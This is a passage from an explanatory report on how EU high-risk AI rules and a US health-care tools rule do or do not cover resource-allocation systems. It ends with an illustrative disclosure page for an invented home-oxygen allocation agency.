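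LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, says the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the department might later read the tools rule the same way. That would matter for allocation formulas because they can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

### Which systems fall outside both?

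The US tools rule doesn't cover inventory, materials or supply chain management when these are unrelated to clinical decisions. The EU's list leaves out most commercial logistics. It does cover some critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, but only where AI serves as a safety component, and the draft guidelines distinguish safety functions from optimization. This is how the two sets of rules probably apply to some of the systems in earlier sections:

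| System | EU high-risk rules | US tools rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software that ranks a manufacturer's customers | No | No |
| A supplier's rationing of IV fluid among hospitals | Probably not, because the recipients are organizations | Probably not |
| A retailer's exclusion of ZIP codes from its delivery routes | No | No |
| A charity's routing of surplus food | Probably not | No |
| A hospital's program for moving stock between wards | Probably not | Only if it affects clinical decisions |
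| A triage score | Only if it counts as AI | Yes |

Other laws can still apply. Washington's attorney general, for example, sued Amazon over what it had told customers. But neither set of rules would require the IV-fluid supplier to explain why it first gave distributors a smaller percentage than direct customers, even though patients' care could depend on that choice.

### A one-page disclosure

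An institution can disclose its choices without waiting for a law. The disclosure should compare the chosen plan with the highest-scoring plan that changes who loses most. The plan with the second-highest score is seldom a useful comparison, because it might differ only in where one machine goes.

The following page is an illustration for the invented oxygen agency. It combines the trade-off frontiers, minimum guarantees and group comparisons described earlier.

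| Oxygen machine allocation, winter plan | |
|---|---|
| What the program counts | Hospital admissions prevented. Comfort, deaths at home and strain on carers don't count. |
| For whom | 1,400 adults with a prescription for home oxygen. Each admission counts the same, whatever the patient's age or area. |
| Over what period | 90 days from 1 December. Benefits after that don't count. |
| Who is excluded | 40 people without a reliable electricity supply, 28 of them in the Hills. They are not among the 1,400. |
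| Who loses most | The Hills, where none of the 350 people in need gets a machine. On the Coast, 50 of 350 go without. In the City, nobody does. |
| Why | Installation takes 27 days in the Hills, 9 on the Coast and none in the City. |
| What the next-best plan would change | Meeting at least half of the need in every area would give machines to 175 people in the Hills. It would take them from 125 people on the Coast and 50 in the City, and lead to about 8 more admissions. |
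| What more supply would change | Another 400 machines would meet everyone's need and prevent about 58 more admissions. |
| Who is responsible | The medical director approved this plan and can change it. The agency publishes results by area and severity of illness every two weeks. Patients can appeal through their doctor. |
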